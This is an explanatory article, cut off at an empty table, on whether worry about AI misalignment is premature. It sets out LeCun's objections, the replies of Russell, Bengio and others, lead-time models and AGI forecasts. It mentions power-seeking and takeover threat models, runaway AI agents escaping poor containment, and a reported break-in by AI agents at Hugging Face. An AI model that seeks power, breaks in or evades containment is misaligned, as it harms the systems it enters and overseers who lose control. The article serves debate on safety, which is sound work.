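# Is AI misalignment a premature concern? The argument from distant general AI, and Yann LeCun's objections to the alignment framing

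## What alignment means and what the dispute is about

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it pursues the objectives its designers or users intend. Researchers also use "alignment" for their efforts to build such systems. A misaligned system pursues some other objective, and some computer scientists fear that a misaligned machine more capable than people could do harm too great to undo.

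Others think this fear is premature. According to their "prematurity argument," machines with human abilities are far off and nobody has a design for one, so work on their safety, or worry about it, should wait. The best-known person to make this argument is Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the methods behind today's AI. He also objects to the alignment framing itself. He argues that people have coped with badly chosen objectives for millennia, that machines will have no drive to dominate anyone, and that engineers can build safeguards into machines' objectives. Some critics also complain that nobody has clearly defined what counts as misalignment.

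### The basic terms

An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. In a navigation app, it might be travel time. The app estimates how long each possible route will take and offers the fastest.

A large language model (LLM), such as a chatbot that drafts a letter of complaint, is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes a further stage in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the numbers so that answers like the good ones score higher.

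An agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists actions such as creating files, doing things on the web and delegating tasks to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. A chatbot asked about restaurants returns a list, but an agent can also check the calendar, book the table and write to the guests.

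Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single such system could do the accounts, translate a contract and learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as a capable employee. LeCun prefers the term "human-level AI" because he denies that human intelligence is general. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. A cheap chess computer already beats almost everyone at chess, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medicine, engineering and business too. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either AGI or superintelligence.

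An agent asked to delete the duplicate photographs on a laptop is aligned, at least for that task, if it deletes the duplicates and nothing else. A news feed's operators might want to show people articles they will be glad to have read. That is hard to measure, so they have the software maximise clicks, which are easy to count, and the feed fills up with headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. The software maximises clicks well, but it is misaligned because that is not the objective its operators had in mind.

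As a working definition, misalignment is the pursuit by an AI system of objectives other than the intended ones. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), rival definitions share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that researchers often disagree even about what they are trying to align. The operators of a harmful news feed can change it once they notice the trouble. The dispute is mainly about future systems so capable that people might not notice and correct a problem in time.

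### LeCun, Russell and Bengio

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind LLMs. He joined Facebook in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory, later became chief AI scientist at its parent company, Meta, and left in late 2025, the Observer reports. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in 2026 to build systems around world models, components that predict how the world will change after an action. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he blamed poor oversight and "horribly designed" containment for the year's run of incidents with runaway AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

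Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Russell now expects AGI within one to four years, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. He argues in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines do.

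Bengio, LeCun's fellow laureate, teaches at the University of Montreal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he wrote with Clare, Prunkl and many other experts. In late 2026 he argued in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that companies and governments should stop developing ever more capable systems because developers do not know how to deal with misalignment.

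### The exchange of 2019

Seven years earlier, the three men had debated the matter on Facebook. On 26 September 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that this fear distracts from more likely problems such as AI weapons and lost jobs. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to the article with a short quotation.

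A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that LeCun had never answered the reason for the worry. Olds wrote that people who fear power-seeking AI think power and survival are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. They do not suppose that anyone will install a lust for power. Russell backed the objection with an example about a machine that fetches coffee. When Bengio asked LeCun about Russell's point, LeCun gave five numbered answers. Zador mostly took LeCun's side, and Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah and Yuri Barzov joined in. Partway through, Bengio summarised both positions and asked what remained in dispute. A reader later copied the conversation, tidied the formatting and published it as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

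### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who calls misalignment a premature concern may mean any of the following:

- Human-level AI is far off.
- Nobody can do anything useful about its safety before a design exists.
- Misalignment is not a distinct or well-defined problem.
- Misalignment will be easy to prevent.

The four claims have different kinds of support, and any one of them could be true even if the other three were false. The first is a forecast, the second is about how research works, the third is about a concept, and the fourth is about engineering.

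Alignment work could be worth starting now even if human-level AI is a century away. Experiments on today's systems might teach lessons that carry over to later ones, the problem might have a sharp definition, and solving it might take most of the century. Bengio held a milder version of this view in 2019. He wrote in the thread that such machines were "not for tomorrow", but he thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues" and said it was not clear that people could handle the misalignment of values.

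If human-level AI arrived in five years from an architecture nobody has yet proposed, safety work on older architectures might turn out to be worthless. That would confirm the claim that no useful safety work can be done before a design exists. But the danger would be close, and it could be well defined and very hard to avert. Anyone who believed all this would have no reason to relax and some reason to slow the new design down.

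The concept of misalignment might also be confused, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. The word may group together software faults, careless instructions and bad incentives that have no common cause. Cancer is also a name for many diseases with different causes. Doctors study them separately and treat some of them well, but still lose patients to others. If misalignment is a similar collection of problems, we can't infer from that when human-level AI will come, whether researchers can start on the separate problems today, or how hard those problems will be to solve.

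Prevention might also be easy even if human-level AI is a year away. In the thread, LeCun compared safeguards to a car's brakes, which no sensible manufacturer leaves out. Brakes solve a well-defined problem, and engineers can develop and test them before the rest of the car is designed. If safeguards are like brakes, easy prevention is compatible with a short wait for human-level AI, a clear concept of alignment and useful early work.

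Even Zador and LeCun, who wrote the 2019 article together, disagreed on these points. Zador granted in the thread that aligning values was important and unsolved, but he complained that talk of killer robots drew attention away from more serious issues. LeCun expected alignment to be much less difficult.

### Where LeCun stands on the four

LeCun affirms three of the claims more or less outright. On distance, he tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, but he thinks the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the expectation that LLMs will get there "complete BS". He kept to this view in November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence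 had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. How far off he thinks human-level AI is remains less certain. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, an undated summary of one of his talks, reports that he is hopeful of reaching it within five to ten years, which many people would not consider distant.

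LeCun stated the need for a design most clearly in the 2019 thread. He wrote that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of non-trivial intelligence, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial phrase for a debate that no evidence could settle. He was just as firm that controlling autonomous AI systems would be "much, much easier" than controlling people and organisations has been, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective function directly, whereas parents and lawmakers can only shape human behaviour from outside. He still held this view in October 2026, when he told reporters in Seoul that under proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

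On the remaining claim, that misalignment is not a distinct or well-defined problem, LeCun's position is narrower than that of critics who find the word too vague to use. He uses the word himself, and in 2019 he agreed with Russell that designing good objectives is hard. But he denies that the difficulty is new or unique to machines. In his view, societies already face it whenever they write laws to make corporations and governments act for the common good.

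LeCun's view that there is no design yet to reason about is in some tension with his confidence that safeguards will be easy to add. He would presumably answer that he doesn't need a finished design, because he is relying on a general feature, an objective function that the makers can edit. That seems fair, but a feature definite enough to support his confidence is also definite enough to study. Researchers could test, for example, whether editing an objective reliably changes what a system does, so useful work can begin before the design is finished.

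In 2019, LeCun could say that nobody had a good design for a machine that devises new strategies to meet an objective in the real world. By 2025, in a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he was urging researchers to build systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective and are "controllable and safe by design". AMI Labs is now trying to build them.

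## The argument that it is too early to worry

The prematurity argument starts from the distance of human-level AI and gets to delay with the help of several other premises:

1. Human-level AI is far off.
2. Nobody can yet know what it will look like.
3. Safety work done without a design is worth little.
4. The people who do such work now could be doing something more useful.
5. So the work should wait.

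The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that enough time will remain to make the machines safe once somebody has a design. Without that assumption, a person could accept all four premises and still conclude that we are in trouble.

### Mars and the angels

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview in early 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that people may have colonised Mars in a few hundred years and may be dying of pollution there, but nobody can do anything productive about it today.

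The interview contains all four premises. Ng thought evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", because translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any person could in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people. He said of the distant danger, "I don't know how to productively work on that." He was more worried about jobs, and expected software to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

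A year later, Ng put it more briefly, telling a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," according to Fortune (2016). He added that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the subject, but he didn't want to be on one. His estimate of how far away general AI is has since come down. In 2019 he said it might be hundreds or thousands of years away, according to Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*. By February 2026 he was talking about decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. The Mars comparison fits a wait of centuries much better than one of decades.

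LeCun's remark about the sex of angels is more about the lack of a design for general AI than about how far away it is. In the 2019 thread, Bengio had suggested that future AI systems might foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives, and that others could police rogue machines. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records that he then complained there was no design to argue about, but nobody had a design for the AI police he proposed either.

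In a 2023 interview quoted by Business Insider, LeCun said the debate on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. He evidently doesn't think LLMs meet this standard, since he was still dismissing them as a path to humanlike intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

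*AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptics' arguments (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Littman objected to proposals for specific mechanisms but thought it was fine to raise awareness and explore possibilities.

### Whether there will be time later

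The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agrees that AI will eventually deserve a good deal of effort because it will be a big part of the world. But he argues that we will know more about it later, and will have more resources to work with if we save them now. He thinks it makes no sense to build up a research field long before anyone needs it, and compares this to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worries that the public may learn to ignore experts who warn about AI for decades before it becomes an acute problem.

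Hanson allows for an exception. If AI might leap to enormous power very quickly and in one place, people would have to prepare early, because they couldn't tell when the leap was coming and could do little about it afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this scenario, known as "foom". Hanson thinks it unlikely because innovation usually consists of many small steps and a few bigger ones. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He expects AI to improve in much the same way, so that its problems show up in concrete form before it is too late to fix them. He returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), where he complained that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years.

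LeCun also argues from gradual progress. 박 reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops step by step in many separate fields, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule over people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the point with a joke, which Schneier (2023) quotes with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. Brooks says the "quite annoying" machines will come first, then "the really grumpy machines", then somewhat belligerent ones, all long before any that are truly malevolent.

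Gradual progress will help only if people recognise the warnings and have time to act on them. Anyone who plans to wait for a warning should therefore say in advance what would count as one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem at least as bad as Brooks's annoying machines, yet LeCun blames the year's incidents on poor oversight and containment. He may be right about the cause, but if people can explain away each incident as carelessness, they may take a long time to recognise a warning.

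### Four meanings of "premature"

People who call worry about misaligned AI premature may mean that it is too early to know whether the danger is real, to make progress on the problem, to give it priority, or to legislate. These claims depend on different premises.

The claim that it's too early to know whether the danger is real requires only the premise that nobody knows what human-level AI will look like. It doesn't depend on human-level AI being far off, because a design that is unknown today could appear next year. LeCun's remark about the angels fits this argument best. But the same ignorance means we can't call the machines safe either. An engineer who hasn't seen the drawings of a bridge can't say whether it will hold, and she would ask for them before letting anyone drive across.

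Littman thinks it's too early to make progress, at least on specific mechanisms. This view also assumes that safety work is worth little without a design for the AI. That assumption would hold just as well a year before the design appeared, so here too it doesn't matter how far away general AI is.

People who think it's too early to prioritize the problem have to believe that human-level AI is far off, that other work would do more good in the meantime, and that there will be time for safety later. They can still believe that early safety work has some value. Hanson argues along these lines, and Ng's remark about the committees suggests a similar view.

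People who think it's too early to legislate also start from the premise that we don't yet know how future AI will be designed. They add a premise not on the numbered list, that badly aimed rules would do harm. In 2023, LeCun compared regulating AI to regulating the aviation industry before modern aeroplanes existed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He also accused companies that wanted such rules of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to suit themselves. Someone could accept this argument against regulation and still want many more safety researchers.

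### The replies of Russell, Bengio and Yampolskiy

Russell replies to Ng that when we should start to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. We would start at once, because we couldn't say in advance how much time we needed. In another example from the book, retold by TIME, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

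Hanson accepts Russell's principle. He says that the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until we need it. His example of the year 1000 is persuasive because the gap is a thousand years, and it would be much less persuasive if the gap were thirty. So the two men differ mainly over timing. Hanson said in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away and that he would be very surprised to find a broadly experienced AI researcher who thought the field was almost there. Russell now thinks it is at most four years away.

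The asteroid comparison shows that distance alone is a poor reason to wait, but it doesn't address the premise that we don't know what we would be working on. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and the date of impact, and engineers would know that they had to push it off course. The comparison also omits a difference that favours Hanson, which is that weaker AI systems come before stronger ones and people can practise on them, while asteroids don't arrive in order of size.

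Russell also objects that Ng's comparison makes the danger sound far-fetched. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. That correction is fair, but the planners of such a trip would know exactly what people need to breathe, whereas nobody knows as well what would make a machine safe when it hasn't been designed yet.

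Bengio replied in 2019 that people could already start thinking about the problem, which is milder than Russell's comparison, and he gave an example of useful thinking. LeCun had likened an AI system that sets another system's objective to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. There, one neural network, the generator, might produce fake photographs while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator to fool it, the generator ends up making the same sort of picture repeatedly. A machine that judged other machines' behaviour might be just as easy to fool.

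Bengio had thus found a possible flaw in a safety proposal for machines that nobody knew how to build. This is weak evidence against the premise that such work is worth little, because the flaw might not carry over to a quite different design. His conclusion was also modest. Ng, who didn't mind the committees, could accept that it was time to start thinking and still believe that a few dozen people were enough.

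Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts objections to concern about AI risk into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). The groups cover priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous points. He splits the prematurity argument between two of them, listing "Too Far", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Something Else is More Important" under priorities and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" under safety research.

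Yampolskiy answers the "Too Far" objection by arguing that superintelligence might come early, and that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, so we should be glad of any extra time and use it. He says much the same to those who see no path from current AI to superintelligence. Against the claim that safety work can't be done today, he points to the many papers that safety researchers, including him, have already published. To people who think climate change or pandemics matter more, he replies that a safe superintelligence could help solve those problems too.

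These answers are weaker than Russell's. Almost anything may come sooner or later than people expect, and we need some idea of how likely that is to decide what to do. The papers show that people can write about AI safety, but Littman doubted whether the work would be useful when the machines came. The point about climate change assumes that early safety work will succeed, which the sceptics question. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy later compared waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The analogy is limited because a fire extinguisher is cheap and was invented for a danger that people already understood.

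### A worked example of lead time

Russell's principle is easy to put into symbols. Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in T years, that safety research needs L years (its lead time), and that people wait d years before they begin. The research will be ready in year L + d, so it will be late if

T < L + d.

Suppose, for illustration, that general AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 40% chance of arriving within 20, and that alignment research takes 10 years. If the research starts today, there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before it is finished. Waiting 10 years to start doubles that chance to 40%, even though AI in this example will probably take more than 20 years to arrive.

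Ng's figures from 2015 give a different result. If AI can't arrive for at least 100 years and the research takes 10, people can wait for 90 years and still finish on time. The chance of an early arrival therefore matters more than the average forecast. Hanson illustrates this with an average forecast of two centuries. If AI were equally likely to appear in any given year, there would be a half-percent chance of it next year, and he grants that this would be a reason to do something. With 10 years of research to complete, a ten-year wait would raise the chance of being late from about 5% to nearly 10%. But if progress is smooth and AI takes two centuries, plus or minus 10%, the chance of being late is zero with or without the wait.

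Hanson could also object that people don't have to wait for a fixed period and could start the research when they see signs of human-level AI. The research would then be late if it took longer than the time between those signs and the arrival of human-level AI. If it takes six months, there is little to worry about, but if it takes 10 years, somebody would have to recognise a decade ahead that human-level AI was coming and persuade everyone else. Nobody knows how long the research will take.

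### When early work is less effective

The example so far assumes that a year of research today is worth as much as a year of research later. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts this in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, arguing that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Somebody who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

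This can greatly change the result. For example, the illustrative chances could still be spread evenly at two percentage points a year, and the research could take 10 fully effective years, but with work in the first decade counting for less.

| Value of a year's work in the first decade | Finished if people start now | Chance of being late | Chance of being late after a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
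| Full | Year 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Half | Year 15 | 30% | 40% |
| A tenth | Year 19 | 38% | 40% |

If a year of early work is worth a tenth of a year of later work, ten years of early work save only one year later on and reduce the risk by two percentage points. Whether that justifies ten years of researchers' careers depends on what else they could do and how bad it would be to be late. The reduction would be worth a great deal if the risk is extinction, but perhaps not if it is an expensive nuisance.

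The table probably understates the value of early work, because nearsightedness depends on how far away human-level AI is. If it arrives in eight years, today's researchers are close enough to it that their work should be fairly well aimed. Their work is most likely to be wasted if AI takes fifty years, but then there is plenty of time to redo it. When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was about 26 years away. That date is now about 14 years away.

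Ord still thought that some work is more valuable when done early, such as training people, attracting others to the field and finding out whether it is heading in the wrong direction. An hour spent training or recruiting people might be worth ten times as much early as late. He also allowed for some early technical research to establish whether the risk is credible, which is hard to reconcile with the view that research should wait because it is too early to know whether the risk is real.

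Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so extra staff can't speed it up much. This is the best reason to think the lead time might be long, but Ord was less certain of it than of his other points. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, asked how to divide safety work between two possibilities. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, calls them "AI soon", meaning within 20 years, and "AI later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so that the thousandth year of a researcher's work adds only a hundredth as much as the tenth. If AI comes later, many more people will have worked on its safety by then,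 and one more researcher today will make less difference. He compared the value v of a little extra work on the soon problem (S) and the later problem (L) with this formula:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that each problem will receive before somebody needs the answer. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute for estimates. The median guesses were that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that today's work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the less likely problem was worth about three times as much.

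His other model assumes that work done today attracts more work in future. It multiplies the ratio of probabilities by the ratio of the work already done on the two problems, for which the median guess was 3. The result is 0.66, which favours work on the later problem by a factor of about 1.5. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, finds that spending more now is probably better.

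Cotton-Barratt put little trust in the exact figures, with good reason. He had eight guesses for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios, all from people at an institute that studied such risks. Taking the lowest guess for every term in the first model gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. He also assumed that safety work was valuable, which someone like Littman would dispute.

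Still, the models' results depend heavily on the chance of an early arrival. His "soon" period runs to 2035, so more than half of it has passed. If the two periods were equally likely and the other median guesses stayed the same, the ratio in favour of work on early arrival would be 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second.

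## What "far off" means and how far off human-level AI looks

Waiting to address misalignment is safe only if human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive early. Forecasts of its arrival now range from 2027 to the next century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they are also predicting the dates of different milestones.

### What forecasters are dating

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a machine must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. The second is which tasks count, with answers ranging from anything at all to the important things people can do.

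OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. Dan Hendrycks, Bengio and others define it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Suppose a program does the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers better than they do but can't control a robot. It would probably meet Hassabis's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues criticize for seeming to leave out physical tasks such as walking. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much valuable work people do at desks. LeCun wouldn't call it human-level, since he often points out that no robot can do what a cat can.

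The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades, even within a single survey. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close together. The gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

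### LeCun's objection to "general"

LeCun explained his dislike of the term AGI on a podcast in December 2025. He said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, and that their sense of being general is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything computable. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was impressed that people had invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

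Goldfeder and colleagues answered two months later that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention. They write that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

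So far, this is a dispute about the word "general". LeCun and Hassabis both accept that brains are finite and specialised, and that people can still learn a remarkable range of skills. When Hassabis calls human intelligence general, he doesn't mean that a person could learn everything in practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues expected this objection and reply that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because researchers who take people as the model of generality will try to copy people. They would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. But anyone who fears AGI has at least as much reason to fear this machine, and dropping the word "general" doesn't make it safer or more distant.

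LeCun and Hassabis agree more about what current systems lack than their argument suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said today's systems were "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, notes that Hassabis's list of missing pieces includes world models, which LeCun's company is trying to build, and continual learning, the ability to learn all the time rather than only when engineers retrain the system.

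LeCun and Hassabis differ more over the pace. LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis's DeepMind colleague Shane Legg thinks a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. The Decoder reports that Hassabis said in 2026 that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, meaning the start of a period of explosive AI progress.

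### Why LeCun expects LLMs to fall short

One of his arguments is about data. An LLM learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model may see about 20 trillion of them in training. LeCun compares this with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years of life. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, a Vietnamese report from December 2026, gives the figures he uses:

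- Model: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes.

He rounds both to about 100 terabytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read that much text, yet a four-year-old has already seen as much raw data. LeCun told a summit in Delhi that 100 terabytes is about 30 minutes of YouTube uploads, and concluded that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by training only on text, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

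The byte counts are weaker evidence than they seem. By this measure, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it repetitive. Children who are born blind miss the whole 115 terabytes and still learn to reason. A better argument is that the kind of data may matter more than the amount, because children push things, drop them and see what happens. But this argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards the attempts that succeed. In maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer, a model can therefore learn from the results of its own actions.

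LeCun also argues that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs can't. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the LLM agents that now finish software tasks lasting hours. Either they predict consequences well enough for that work, or the work doesn't require such prediction. He may mean that LLMs can't predict consequences reliably in the physical world, where his evidence is much better.

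A related argument concerns errors that build up over a long answer. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its chance of getting through n steps is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making none is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this result from one of LeCun's lectures as a basic flaw of LLMs. But the calculation holds only if nobody, including the model, notices and fixes a mistake. Programmers, for example, often make mistakes, see the code fail when they run it, and try again.

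The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, shows how checking can stop errors from building up in a long piece of work. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By LeCun's formula, if one line in a million had gone wrong at random and beyond repair, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million. Two organisations nevertheless certified the proof within a day. The formula is a better guide to work that nobody can check until the end, such as choosing which problem to spend six weeks on, a choice Alpöge made himself.

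LeCun's remaining argument is that LLMs don't understand the physical world. NDTV reports that after the Riemann announcement he complained that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, and that two readers replied. One said that a 17-year-old learner has had 17 years of training, and the other said that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. The first reply supports LeCun, because he thinks LLMs lack those years of living in the physical world. The second shows that a machine can be useful well before it meets his standard. Still, he is right that no robot can do what an eight-year-old can.

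In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI replays accumulated human knowledge "except in mathematics and software development", as 박 reports. These exceptions are awkward for someone who expects slow progress, because people build AI with mathematics and software.

### LeCun's own timetable

LeCun has been much more consistent about LLMs than about dates. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In February 2026, he said AGI was still years away. In June, the Observer reports, he hoped world models would lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence" but said this would not happen in the next year. By September, according to Alliancy, he was saying an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge at some point, though not within three years.

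That last statement rules out superhuman AI until about September 2029 but leaves the years after it open. It is compatible with the five to ten years he has also mentioned for human-level AI. Even if LeCun is right about everything, such machines could arrive in the early 2030s, and a ten-year safety programme started today would finish too late. His timetable is a good reason to dismiss predictions for next year, but it gives little reason to delay safety work.

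### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it was as likely to come before 2050 as after, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

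In July 2026, the combined forecast of volunteers on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

Other forecasters have stopped dating AGI and chosen milestones they think matter more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that could take over all AI research from AI that could do every task on a computer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November 2026, and Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change. But he disagrees with the group about the chance of superintelligent AI researchers in 2027, which he puts at under 50%, though "not so far under". He also reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take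 over within 6 to 12 months.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
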